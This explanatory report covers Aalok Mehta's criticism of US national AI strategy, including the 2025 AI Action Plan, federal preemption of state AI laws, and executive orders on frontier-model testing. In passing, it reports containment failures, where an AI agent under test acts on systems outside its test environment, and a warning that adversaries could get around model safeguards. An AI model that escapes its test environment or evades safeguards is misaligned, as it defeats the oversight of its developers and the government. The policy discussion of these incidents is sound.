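# Aalok Mehta on US national AI strategy and the 2025 AI Action Plan

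## The AI Action Plan and Mehta's position as a critic of it

Aalok Mehta directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and writes about how the Trump administration carries out its artificial intelligence strategy. The fullest statement of that strategy is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. Mehta joined CSIS more than three months later. His published criticism deals mainly with the presidential orders that followed the plan, which build on choices the White House made in July 2025.

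### Where the plan came from

The plan began with an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that a president can issue without a vote in Congress and a later president can revoke. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 23 January, he signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes its aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

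Officials had 180 days to write the plan. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists three authors: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who took part as national security adviser. Kratsios described how the plan was written at a CSIS event a week after its release, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said his office had asked the public for ideas and received 10,000 responses, including some from AI companies, banks and Hollywood stars. He also said fear had driven almost all of the Biden administration's decisions on AI, and complained in particular of its "very weird, arbitrary limits" around testing models before release.

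The plan is a 23-page document with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Published counts of its recommendations differ. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) puts the number at more than 90, while *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), from the law firm Akin Gump, puts it at over 100. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has 103 bulleted actions: 58 on innovation, 29 on infrastructure and 16 on diplomacy and security. One of them, about keeping national security evaluations of AI up to date, appears twice word for word, which leaves 102 distinct actions. The origin of the "more than 90" figure is unclear. It may be a cautious round number from launch day, and it is technically correct.

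Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the release:

- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" aims at faster federal approval for data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" created a Commerce Department programme to help sell American AI abroad.
- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first.

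By design, the executive branch can attempt almost everything in the plan without Congress. *America's AI Action Plan*, a launch-day post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional whose author worked on the plan, describes the task as laying foundations with the tools already available. CSET saw this approach as a limit, since the proposals are still only proposals and focus on the near term. The plan differs most from Mehta's position here, because his main demand is for legislation.

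### The passages that matter for Mehta's arguments

Under the plan, federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but the federal government should also "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". The plan defines neither term. The Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies that award discretionary AI funding so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, would examine whether state AI rules interfere with its legal duties. The plan's 103 recommendations do not include asking Congress for preemption, which is the overriding of state law by federal law.

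Congress had just rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argued in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the administration now wanted to use funding to similar effect, and that the strength of the threat would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related". Trump's December 2025 order, which Mehta criticized in his first commentary on the subject, kept the funding threat and added lawsuits.

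Testing gets more space in the plan than its deregulatory reputation would suggest. The agency in charge is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models for national security risks. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under Biden (Fortune, 2026). CAISI has a part in 17 of the 103 recommendations. The most important one has it work "in partnership with frontier AI developers" to evaluate frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Nothing in the plan would let CAISI compel a company to hand over a model, or let it delay a release if the results were bad.

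Three of the plan's recommendations deal with responding to AI incidents, mostly by adding AI to existing cybersecurity standards and playbooks. They encourage sharing information about vulnerabilities but do not require a developer to report that one of its systems has escaped, the kind of event Mehta addressed in August 2026.

In a less noticed passage that is closer to Mehta's own reasoning, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that the bottleneck for AI in the United States is slow adoption, above all in large organisations, and not necessarily the supply of models. The causes they list include distrust of the technology, a complicated regulatory landscape and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Mehta also thinks that distrust holds back adoption, but he disagrees with the administration about the remedy. The plan offers places to experiment, voluntary standards and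 a "try-first" culture, while Mehta wants Congress to write rules that the public can believe in.

According to the plan, environmental permitting and other regulation make it almost impossible to build data centres fast enough. Its recommendations include exempting routine data-centre work from environmental review, making wider use of an existing fast-track process and opening federal land to developers. They do not address local opposition. In the view of Mehta and Lauryn Williams, a CSIS colleague, opposition to data centres had become a rare point of agreement between the parties by mid-2026.

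The plan both promotes and restricts technology exports. The Commerce Department would collect industry proposals for full-stack export packages, which would bundle American chips, data, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, with federal support. Kratsios traced the idea to his years of trying to talk foreign ministers out of buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, when the West had no comparable package to sell them. The plan also calls for tighter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips and new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment.

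The plan is mostly critical of international bodies. It says that too many efforts at the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and similar bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. It therefore says the State and Commerce Departments should use the American position in these bodies to argue for approaches that favour innovation. The plan does not specify what model of AI law the United States would offer, and Mehta's later criticism of American diplomacy starts from that omission.

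### How much of it has happened

The best public tally is in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The center compared all 103 recommendations with the public record as of 27 August 2026.

| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
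| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Complete" here means only that an agency has produced the public administrative output the plan called for, such as a set of guidelines or a purchasing scheme, whether or not anything has changed as a result. The last row is hard to interpret because some of that work may have happened out of public view, particularly in defence and intelligence, and some may never have started.

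The details show the same gap between action on paper and practical effect. CAISI published evaluations of the DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 models and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. Its testing programme is operating, but the public record does not show what other agencies do with the findings. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, set up the promised menu of AI tools, but federal auditors found that it and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. A programme that gives researchers access to computing power has reached more than 600 teams. The plan also proposed a financial market in computing power, which does not exist, at least not as a federal project.

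Infrastructure and exports had progressed less. The Wilson Center found selected sites, funding offers and the first data-centre projects in the fast-track permitting process, but no completed data centres or delivered power that could be credited to the plan. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export programme but had not publicly named any priority packages. On biosecurity, the plan called for an enforcement mechanism to make federally funded laboratories use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, but the auditors found no new mechanism.

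Agencies did best where publishing a document was enough, and worse where success depended on construction, money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. The Wilson Center is sympathetic to the plan and attributes slow progress on infrastructure to how hard it has become to build anything in America. It still concludes that executive action won't be enough and that Congress should supply lasting authority and funds. This gives Mehta's case for legislation some support from a source friendlier to the plan, though the Wilson Center is worried about delivery and Mehta is worried about public consent.

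### Mehta's background and writings

According to his CSIS biography, Mehta advised senior leaders at the FCC on wireless and competition issues. He also worked for two White House offices, the Office of Management and Budget and the National Economic Council, on subjects that included self-driving vehicles, 5G and AI. The plan puts the Office of Management and Budget in charge of using funding to put pressure on states. Mehta also held a senior post on the House appropriations staff, covering the agencies that regulate technology, cybersecurity and finance, which is useful experience for judging whether an agency can carry out an order. His doctorate, from the University of Southern California, was on competition between the United States and China in AI.

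Mehta has also worked for two companies that these policies affect, OpenAI and Google, both of which develop frontier models. He led US policy at OpenAI when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 and then ChatGPT. He then advised SeedAI, a nonprofit, before becoming responsible AI policy lead at Google, where he worked on governance, testing and legislation. One of his most critical pieces is about an incident involving OpenAI. When CSIS (2025) announced his appointment on 4 November 2025, Mehta spoke of giving policymakers "concrete tools" for responsible development and broad adoption.

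His writing on the strategy since then is not large. It consists of three commentaries and one report, all for CSIS:

- *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from December 2025, which Mehta wrote alone the day after Trump signed the order against state AI laws.
- *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from June 2026, with Lauryn Williams, on an order about AI and cybersecurity. "Accelerationists" are officials who hold that removing obstacles to AI development matters most in competing with China.
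- *Out of Bounds*, from 24 August 2026, in which Mehta (2026) proposes a government response to containment failures, incidents in which an AI agent under test acts on systems outside its test environment.
- *The State of AI Global Governance*, from 21 September 2026, with Christopher Collins, which ties the subject to a summit between the United States and China.

The sources also include a good deal of spoken material. In April 2026 Mehta took over *The AI Policy Podcast* from its founding host, Gregory Allen, and episodes since then have covered hacking by AI agents, state audit laws and the backlash against data centres. News outlets including Bloomberg, NPR and the *Los Angeles Times* have interviewed or cited him. These sources need more care than the commentaries, because a podcast host does not necessarily share the opinions he draws out of his guests.

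Mehta appears to have published no direct assessment of the AI Action Plan, and neither the December commentary nor the June one mentions it by name. Calling him a critic of the plan is therefore partly an inference, though a reasonable one. The December order turned the plan's funding recommendation into an instruction, the June order dealt with the security risks that the plan had assigned to CAISI, and the government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists both orders on the same page as the plan. Still, Mehta could object to how an order carries out a recommendation without objecting to the recommendation itself.

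CSIS published a collection of assessments of the plan, *Experts React* (2025), in the week of its release. Mehta had not yet joined CSIS, and the contributors, his future colleagues, disagreed with one another. Navin Girishankar, who heads the department that Mehta later joined, praised the plan's ambition but doubted its execution. James Lewis welcomed it, partly because it did not "obsess over" AI risks, which he thought were often imaginary. Leslie Abrahams objected that it would leave ordinary electricity customers paying for the tech companies' power.

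Mehta criticizes the administration's methods but shares its basic goals. In both his December and June commentaries, he assumes, as the plan does, that the United States should lead in AI and that the world should use American products. In December he called preemption "a worthwhile goal". He argues that the administration's methods work against its own aims because they deepen a public distrust of AI that slows adoption at home, and because they leave American diplomats with no domestic law to point to abroad.

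## State AI laws and the case for a federal framework first

Before Trump signed the order that Mehta criticized in December 2025, Congress had twice refused to stop states from regulating AI. The first attempt was a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main tax and spending bill of 2025, that would have barred states from passing or enforcing AI laws for ten years. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, its backers tried to save it by renaming it a "temporary pause", shortening it to five years and exempting laws that are not specific to AI. They also tied it to new money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That vote understates senators' support for preempting state laws, which was strong enough to keep the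 idea alive through weeks of bargaining.

In November, House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws, according to the Center for American Progress report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

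### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump then used the powers he already had. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions to several parts of the government:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.
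- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that make AI models alter truthful outputs, or that may force companies to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
- States on that list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over from building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that pass no such laws or agree not to enforce them.
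- The FCC had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when its own rules override state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- Sacks and Kratsios had to draft a legislative recommendation for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws.

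The recommendation to Congress could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on most aspects of data centres, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Mehta noticed that an earlier leaked draft had put less emphasis on working with Congress, and took the exemptions as a sign that the White House knew how popular such laws were. The exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

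Five months before the order, the Senate rejected a link between broadband money and state AI laws. The order's funding threat brought back a version of that link without a vote.

### Mehta's objection to the sequence

In a CSIS commentary published the next day, Mehta accepts much of the case against a patchwork of state laws. State privacy and data-breach laws already impose heavy compliance costs, he writes, especially on small businesses and startups, and he expects AI laws to cause similar trouble in the coming years. But he objects that the order attacks state laws now and leaves the federal replacement to "some indeterminate point in the future".

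Mehta thinks the administration should postpone the lawsuits and funding threats and work on a bill that could pass. The bill would draw on data from the states' efforts and on ideas that already have wide support, such as model cards (published descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it) and scaling frameworks (developers' own rules for handling more capable models). Preemption would be part of that bill.

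Mehta's condition concerns timing and, more loosely, content. He doesn't say how strict the federal rules should be, whether states could go beyond them, or whether the preemption should expire. Others left this open too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a "deviously simple" consensus after the moratorium fight that there should be no preemption without a national framework. Almost everyone could agree to that because nobody had settled what the framework would contain.

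Mehta also argues that the United States can't credibly ask other countries to align their AI rules while it has no AI law of its own. His other arguments are domestic, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

### Public opinion and the adoption argument

Mehta cites a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent wanted it to prioritize speed. He adds that more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, a share that has clearly risen since before ChatGPT's release.

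Gallup's question was fairly demanding because it mentioned the possible drawbacks of the rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a similar result from an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, in which 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans. These results support Mehta's claim that the administration is out of touch with the public. But respondents weren't asked which level of government should write the rules. Someone who wants AI regulated might be happy for Congress to replace fifty sets of rules with one, which fits Mehta's position better than that of people who oppose preemption altogether.

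He also says that preempting state laws before a federal framework exists will increase public concern about AI and so slow its adoption, while China is investing heavily in adoption and getting promising results. The commentary gives no evidence that preemption will increase concern or that concern will slow adoption. Most Americans may never hear of the order, and those who distrust AI may use it anyway.

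The administration's own AI Action Plan offers some support for this, since it lists distrust and unclear governance among the causes of slow adoption. The effect is also plausible in places like hospitals, schools and city governments, where managers answer to a wary public. However, the same passage of the plan also lists a complicated regulatory landscape as a cause. If that is right, more state laws could slow adoption even while they reassure people.

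Mehta's own examples somewhat weaken his claim that distrust slows AI adoption. He writes that Americans don't want to repeat the mistakes of the social media era, but in that era people complained about the platforms and kept using them. Concern about AI also rose, by his account, over the same years in which chatbots became an everyday tool. His claim is still a reasonable guess, because adoption might have been even faster if people had trusted the technology more. A better test would be to compare similar employers in states with and without AI laws, or to check whether people who distrust AI use it less than others of the same age and occupation. If they use it just as much, his argument would apply only to cautious institutions.

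### Do state laws slow AI development?

Mehta called the order's urgency false. He wrote that there was little evidence that state laws were significantly affecting the pace of AI development, and that many of them addressed real harms.

He says that states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100. The larger number is consistent with other counts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) put the number of pending bills at more than 781 at the end of March. By May, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer had published a *Lawfare* essay called "1,000 AI Bills", which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, cites in a report on preemption. But the total is a misleading measure of burden, because roughly nine in ten of the bills had not become law, and many dealt with matters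 such as deepfakes and children's safety, which have little to do with how a company trains a model.

Supporters of preemption have a good case about compliance costs. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, made it at a debate in December 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. States might also define AI products differently. A large company can hire lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may leave the state. Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepts that preemption would, in principle, make rules more consistent and compliance easier.

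Another complaint is that state rules affect other states. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank quoted in beSpacific's *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws*, objects to audit and transparency requirements that overlap, conflict and extend beyond state borders. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so one large state's rule about how to build it can end up applying nationwide, even though voters elsewhere had no say in it.

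Hundreds of bills in fifty legislatures also spread thin the few people who understand frontier models well. In BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, Josh Vlasto of the political fund Leading the Future complains of laws from people who "don't necessarily have the technical expertise". The fund has more than $100 million, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The head of its advocacy arm confirms in the same article that it supports preemption without new federal consumer protections for AI, a position Mehta rejects.

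These arguments are mostly about the cost of doing business, while Mehta's claim was about the pace of development. Schruers said services might withdraw from a state. To show Mehta was wrong, critics would need examples of models that state laws delayed, or figures on the engineering time the laws took up.

But Mehta's claim was also weaker than it sounds. Many of the laws he counted were less than a year old, so December 2025 was too early to find much effect, even if one was coming. He also points out that Congress has been working on a comprehensive privacy law for more than 20 years, which is a good reason for states to distrust promises of federal legislation. An accelerationist could use the same fact against him, because waiting for such a slow Congress means living with the patchwork of state laws for a long time.

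### States as test beds, and the Colorado case

Mehta thinks the administration should learn from the states, quoting Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 line that a state may "serve as a laboratory". He calls the order's approach to state lawmakers "unnecessarily antagonistic".

Republican states have faced that antagonism too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill under which AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House called the bill unfixable. Fiefia withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to Keith. He too calls the states laboratories. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg goes further than Mehta and argues that many independent experiments will explore more than a single regulator could. He wants Congress to set minimum standards and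 let states exceed them.

Mehta quotes Brandeis's condition that state experiments come "without risk to the rest of the country", but doesn't discuss it. A state rule about deepfakes or AI in housing decisions mostly meets that condition. A rule about how developers build frontier models often won't, for the reason given by the critics of cross-border rules. Fiefia proposes that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Mehta's commentary doesn't make this distinction, and his argument would be stronger if it did.

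Mehta also predicted that the order was unlikely to have its desired effect, because it relied on uncertain legal interpretations and would end up in court. The first big case went better for the administration than he expected. It concerned a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems, which is the only state law that the order singles out. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 and that the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days after that the court blocked enforcement completely. By June, state lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement, and Jung expected the governor to sign it.

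Federal pressure worked quickly in at least one state, Colorado, but it is less clear that the legal theory behind it succeeded. Colorado stopped defending enforcement almost as soon as the federal government got involved, so there was little chance for a contested ruling on how far a state may regulate interstate commerce. A state more committed to its law might have kept fighting.

### The federal proposals of 2026

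The recommendation the order called for appeared on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that, unlike the AI Action Plan, the framework explicitly asks Congress to legislate. Kratsios argued that only Congress could give companies certainty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026). The administration had moved closer to Mehta's position on that point.

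The framework has more than two dozen recommendations, on subjects such as child safety, creators' rights, censorship and workforce training. States would keep their general police powers, zoning and control over their own purchasing, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to a passage quoted in the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The framework also recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to write AI rules, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, finds no detail on how to turn the proposals into law in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). In *Big Headlines, Modest Impact*, Farmer, Brigagliano and Kubik (2026) warn that the country might eliminate state AI law and "not replace it with much".

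The framework meets Mehta's condition on timing, since federal rules and preemption would arrive together, but it falls short on content. It restricts states most clearly on model development, where it offers the least to replace state law.

Mehta discussed the framework with Navin Girishankar at an event on 30 March. According to CSIS's announcement, *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026), the event would cover what was missing from the framework and whether it could get Congress to act, but Mehta does not appear to have published a judgment on the framework.

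In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more substantial proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her to act. The draft came soon after Illinois legislators passed a frontier-model bill, and IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the timing "probably not a coincidence". If so, a state bill helped bring about the federal draft, much as Mehta would have hoped.

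The draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the new federal transparency duties would expire at the same time. The draft had critics in both parties. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Hendrix reported opposition from House Democrats. Mehta covered the draft on his podcast on 11 June, but the episode description gives only the topic.

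On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
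| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records |

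The transparency reports are close to model cards, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte uses that term for them. The risk frameworks are scaling frameworks under another name. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require each developer to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test its models against them and use the results to decide on release. Model cards and scaling frameworks are the two examples Mehta gave seven months earlier.

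The preemption is also narrow. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier models. They would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, and their laws of general application. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and help enforce the act. The act comes closer than any other 2026 proposal to what Mehta asked for.

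Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the preemption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop. Even publishing risk frameworks, a basic duty, wouldn't be required of developers until up to a year after enactment. If the group's reading is right, state rules could lapse before the federal ones begin, which is a smaller version of the problem Mehta found in the order. Congress could fix this by having the preemption and the federal rules take effect on the same day. In December, Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year preemption as too long for such a fast-moving technology, so he would presumably object more to a permanent one.

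The act would also do little about the patchwork of state laws that businesses complain about. The conflicting age-verification laws that Schruers described would stay in force, as would most state rules on deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggested at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and preempt only laws that directly conflict with the federal one. His proposal is compatible with Mehta's condition too, though it falls short of the single national standard that the industry wants.

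Senate negotiators had a tougher draft by September. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would pair preemption with stronger rules than Mehta had asked for, which may make it harder to pass.

A year after Mehta's commentary, states were still writing AI laws and the federal framework existed only in drafts. The House bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. Late that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's larger risks before the midterm elections. Members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a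 Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill they pass would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

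## Testing frontier models and responding to incidents

While Congress worked on its drafts, a new model alarmed administration officials. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. OpenAI soon gave its own select group a preview of a model with similar abilities.

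Until then, the government's testing of frontier models had relied on voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI. CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in early May, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before their public release and study them afterwards. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

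CAISI was doing this on a small budget. In January, Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered it underfunded. The administration had also just dismissed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic employee, after a few days.

Some officials wanted much more than voluntary testing. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said in May that the White House was considering an order under which companies would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". But the draft that reached Trump offered developers a voluntary review and expressly ruled out licensing.

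Even so, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review could become licensing in practice. Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

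### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version in private twelve days later. The main change cut the time the government could have with a model before its release from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has two main parts. One, on defending computer systems, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer to join. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes.

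The other part, on the models, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

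The 30 days therefore come before the partners' early access, and the public may have to wait longer. News summaries often described the period as 30 days before public release, which may understate the government's head start.

Several agencies share the work:

| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Running the clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director; National Security Agency (NSA); Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
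| Designing the tests and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce Department, through its standards institute |
| Deciding which models are covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA; other defence officials |

The NSA is part of the Defense Department. CISA, which protects civilian networks, is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

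### Who won the argument over the order?

In their CSIS commentary, Mehta and Williams think the accelerationists prevailed. They describe the order as a "light-touch" response from an administration with little appetite for regulating the industry, and conclude that concern about Mythos did very little to change the administration's approach. They still call the order "a tentative step in the right direction".

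They doubted that the order would change what developers do. Participation was voluntary, and the leading companies already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Frazier and Rozenshtein had described the May draft in much the same way. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, another think tank, collects reactions from ten experts. One of the ten, Will LaRivee, also said that the order arguably formalized work already under way.

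Mehta and Williams also objected that the offices with much of the government's cyber expertise would only advise the Treasury. That is true of the clearinghouse but not of testing, where the NSA and CISA jointly lead the work and the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

They also saw White House chief of staff Susie Wiles's role in designating covered models as a sign of politics coming before expertise. The White House text gives her less power than this suggests. The agencies must consult her while designing the process, but she isn't on the list of people the NSA director consults about the decision itself.

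CAISI would have been a better example for their argument. The order doesn't name CAISI, even though CAISI had done most of the government's work on frontier models, and its parent institute is consulted only through the commerce secretary. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, warned that a second testing track could leave companies unsure which agency to deal with on which issues.

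In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* for the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren suggests a practical reason for choosing the Treasury, which may be one of the few places with enough capacity left after cuts to the government's cyber workforce. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that CISA had lost a third of its staff, but it still thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks.

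The choice of agency may matter less than the state of the software. Ferren points out that finding flaws is often the easy part, while school districts and water plants struggle to install fixes. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council noted that the government's existing national database of software flaws had a record backlog.

Several of these experts were more positive about the order than Mehta and Williams were. Ferren called it "an important first step". His colleague Vinh Nguyen thought voluntary access could let the government see model abilities that otherwise only developers can see, provided both sides treated it as real collaboration. DeBlanc-Knowles liked that developers would no longer have to invent a release process from scratch, as Anthropic had done, and that the government could strengthen its own systems before a new model came out. Kit Conklin, also of the Atlantic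 Council, said the order struck the right balance between competitiveness and security.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports the order because, although it rules out mandatory licensing, it creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. On this view, a later president or Congress could add legal force without starting again.

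People closer to the administration's internal fight thought the accelerationists had lost. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, said Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". A comment quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls the order both a mistake and a fairly major win for the officials concerned about safety.

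The two sides were judging the same text against different alternatives. The order was weak compared with Hassett's drug-approval idea or with what the public told pollsters it wanted. But in May the accelerationists had preferred no order at all, and they got one nearly identical to the draft they had stopped. The phrase "Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost" in the commentary's title is therefore an overstatement, even on the evidence available in early June.

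### Export controls and the limited release of GPT-5.6

The administration then intervened far more forcefully than Mehta and Williams had expected. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The department used its export-control powers, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. The Brennan Center says another company had apparently warned officials that adversaries could get around the models' safeguards.

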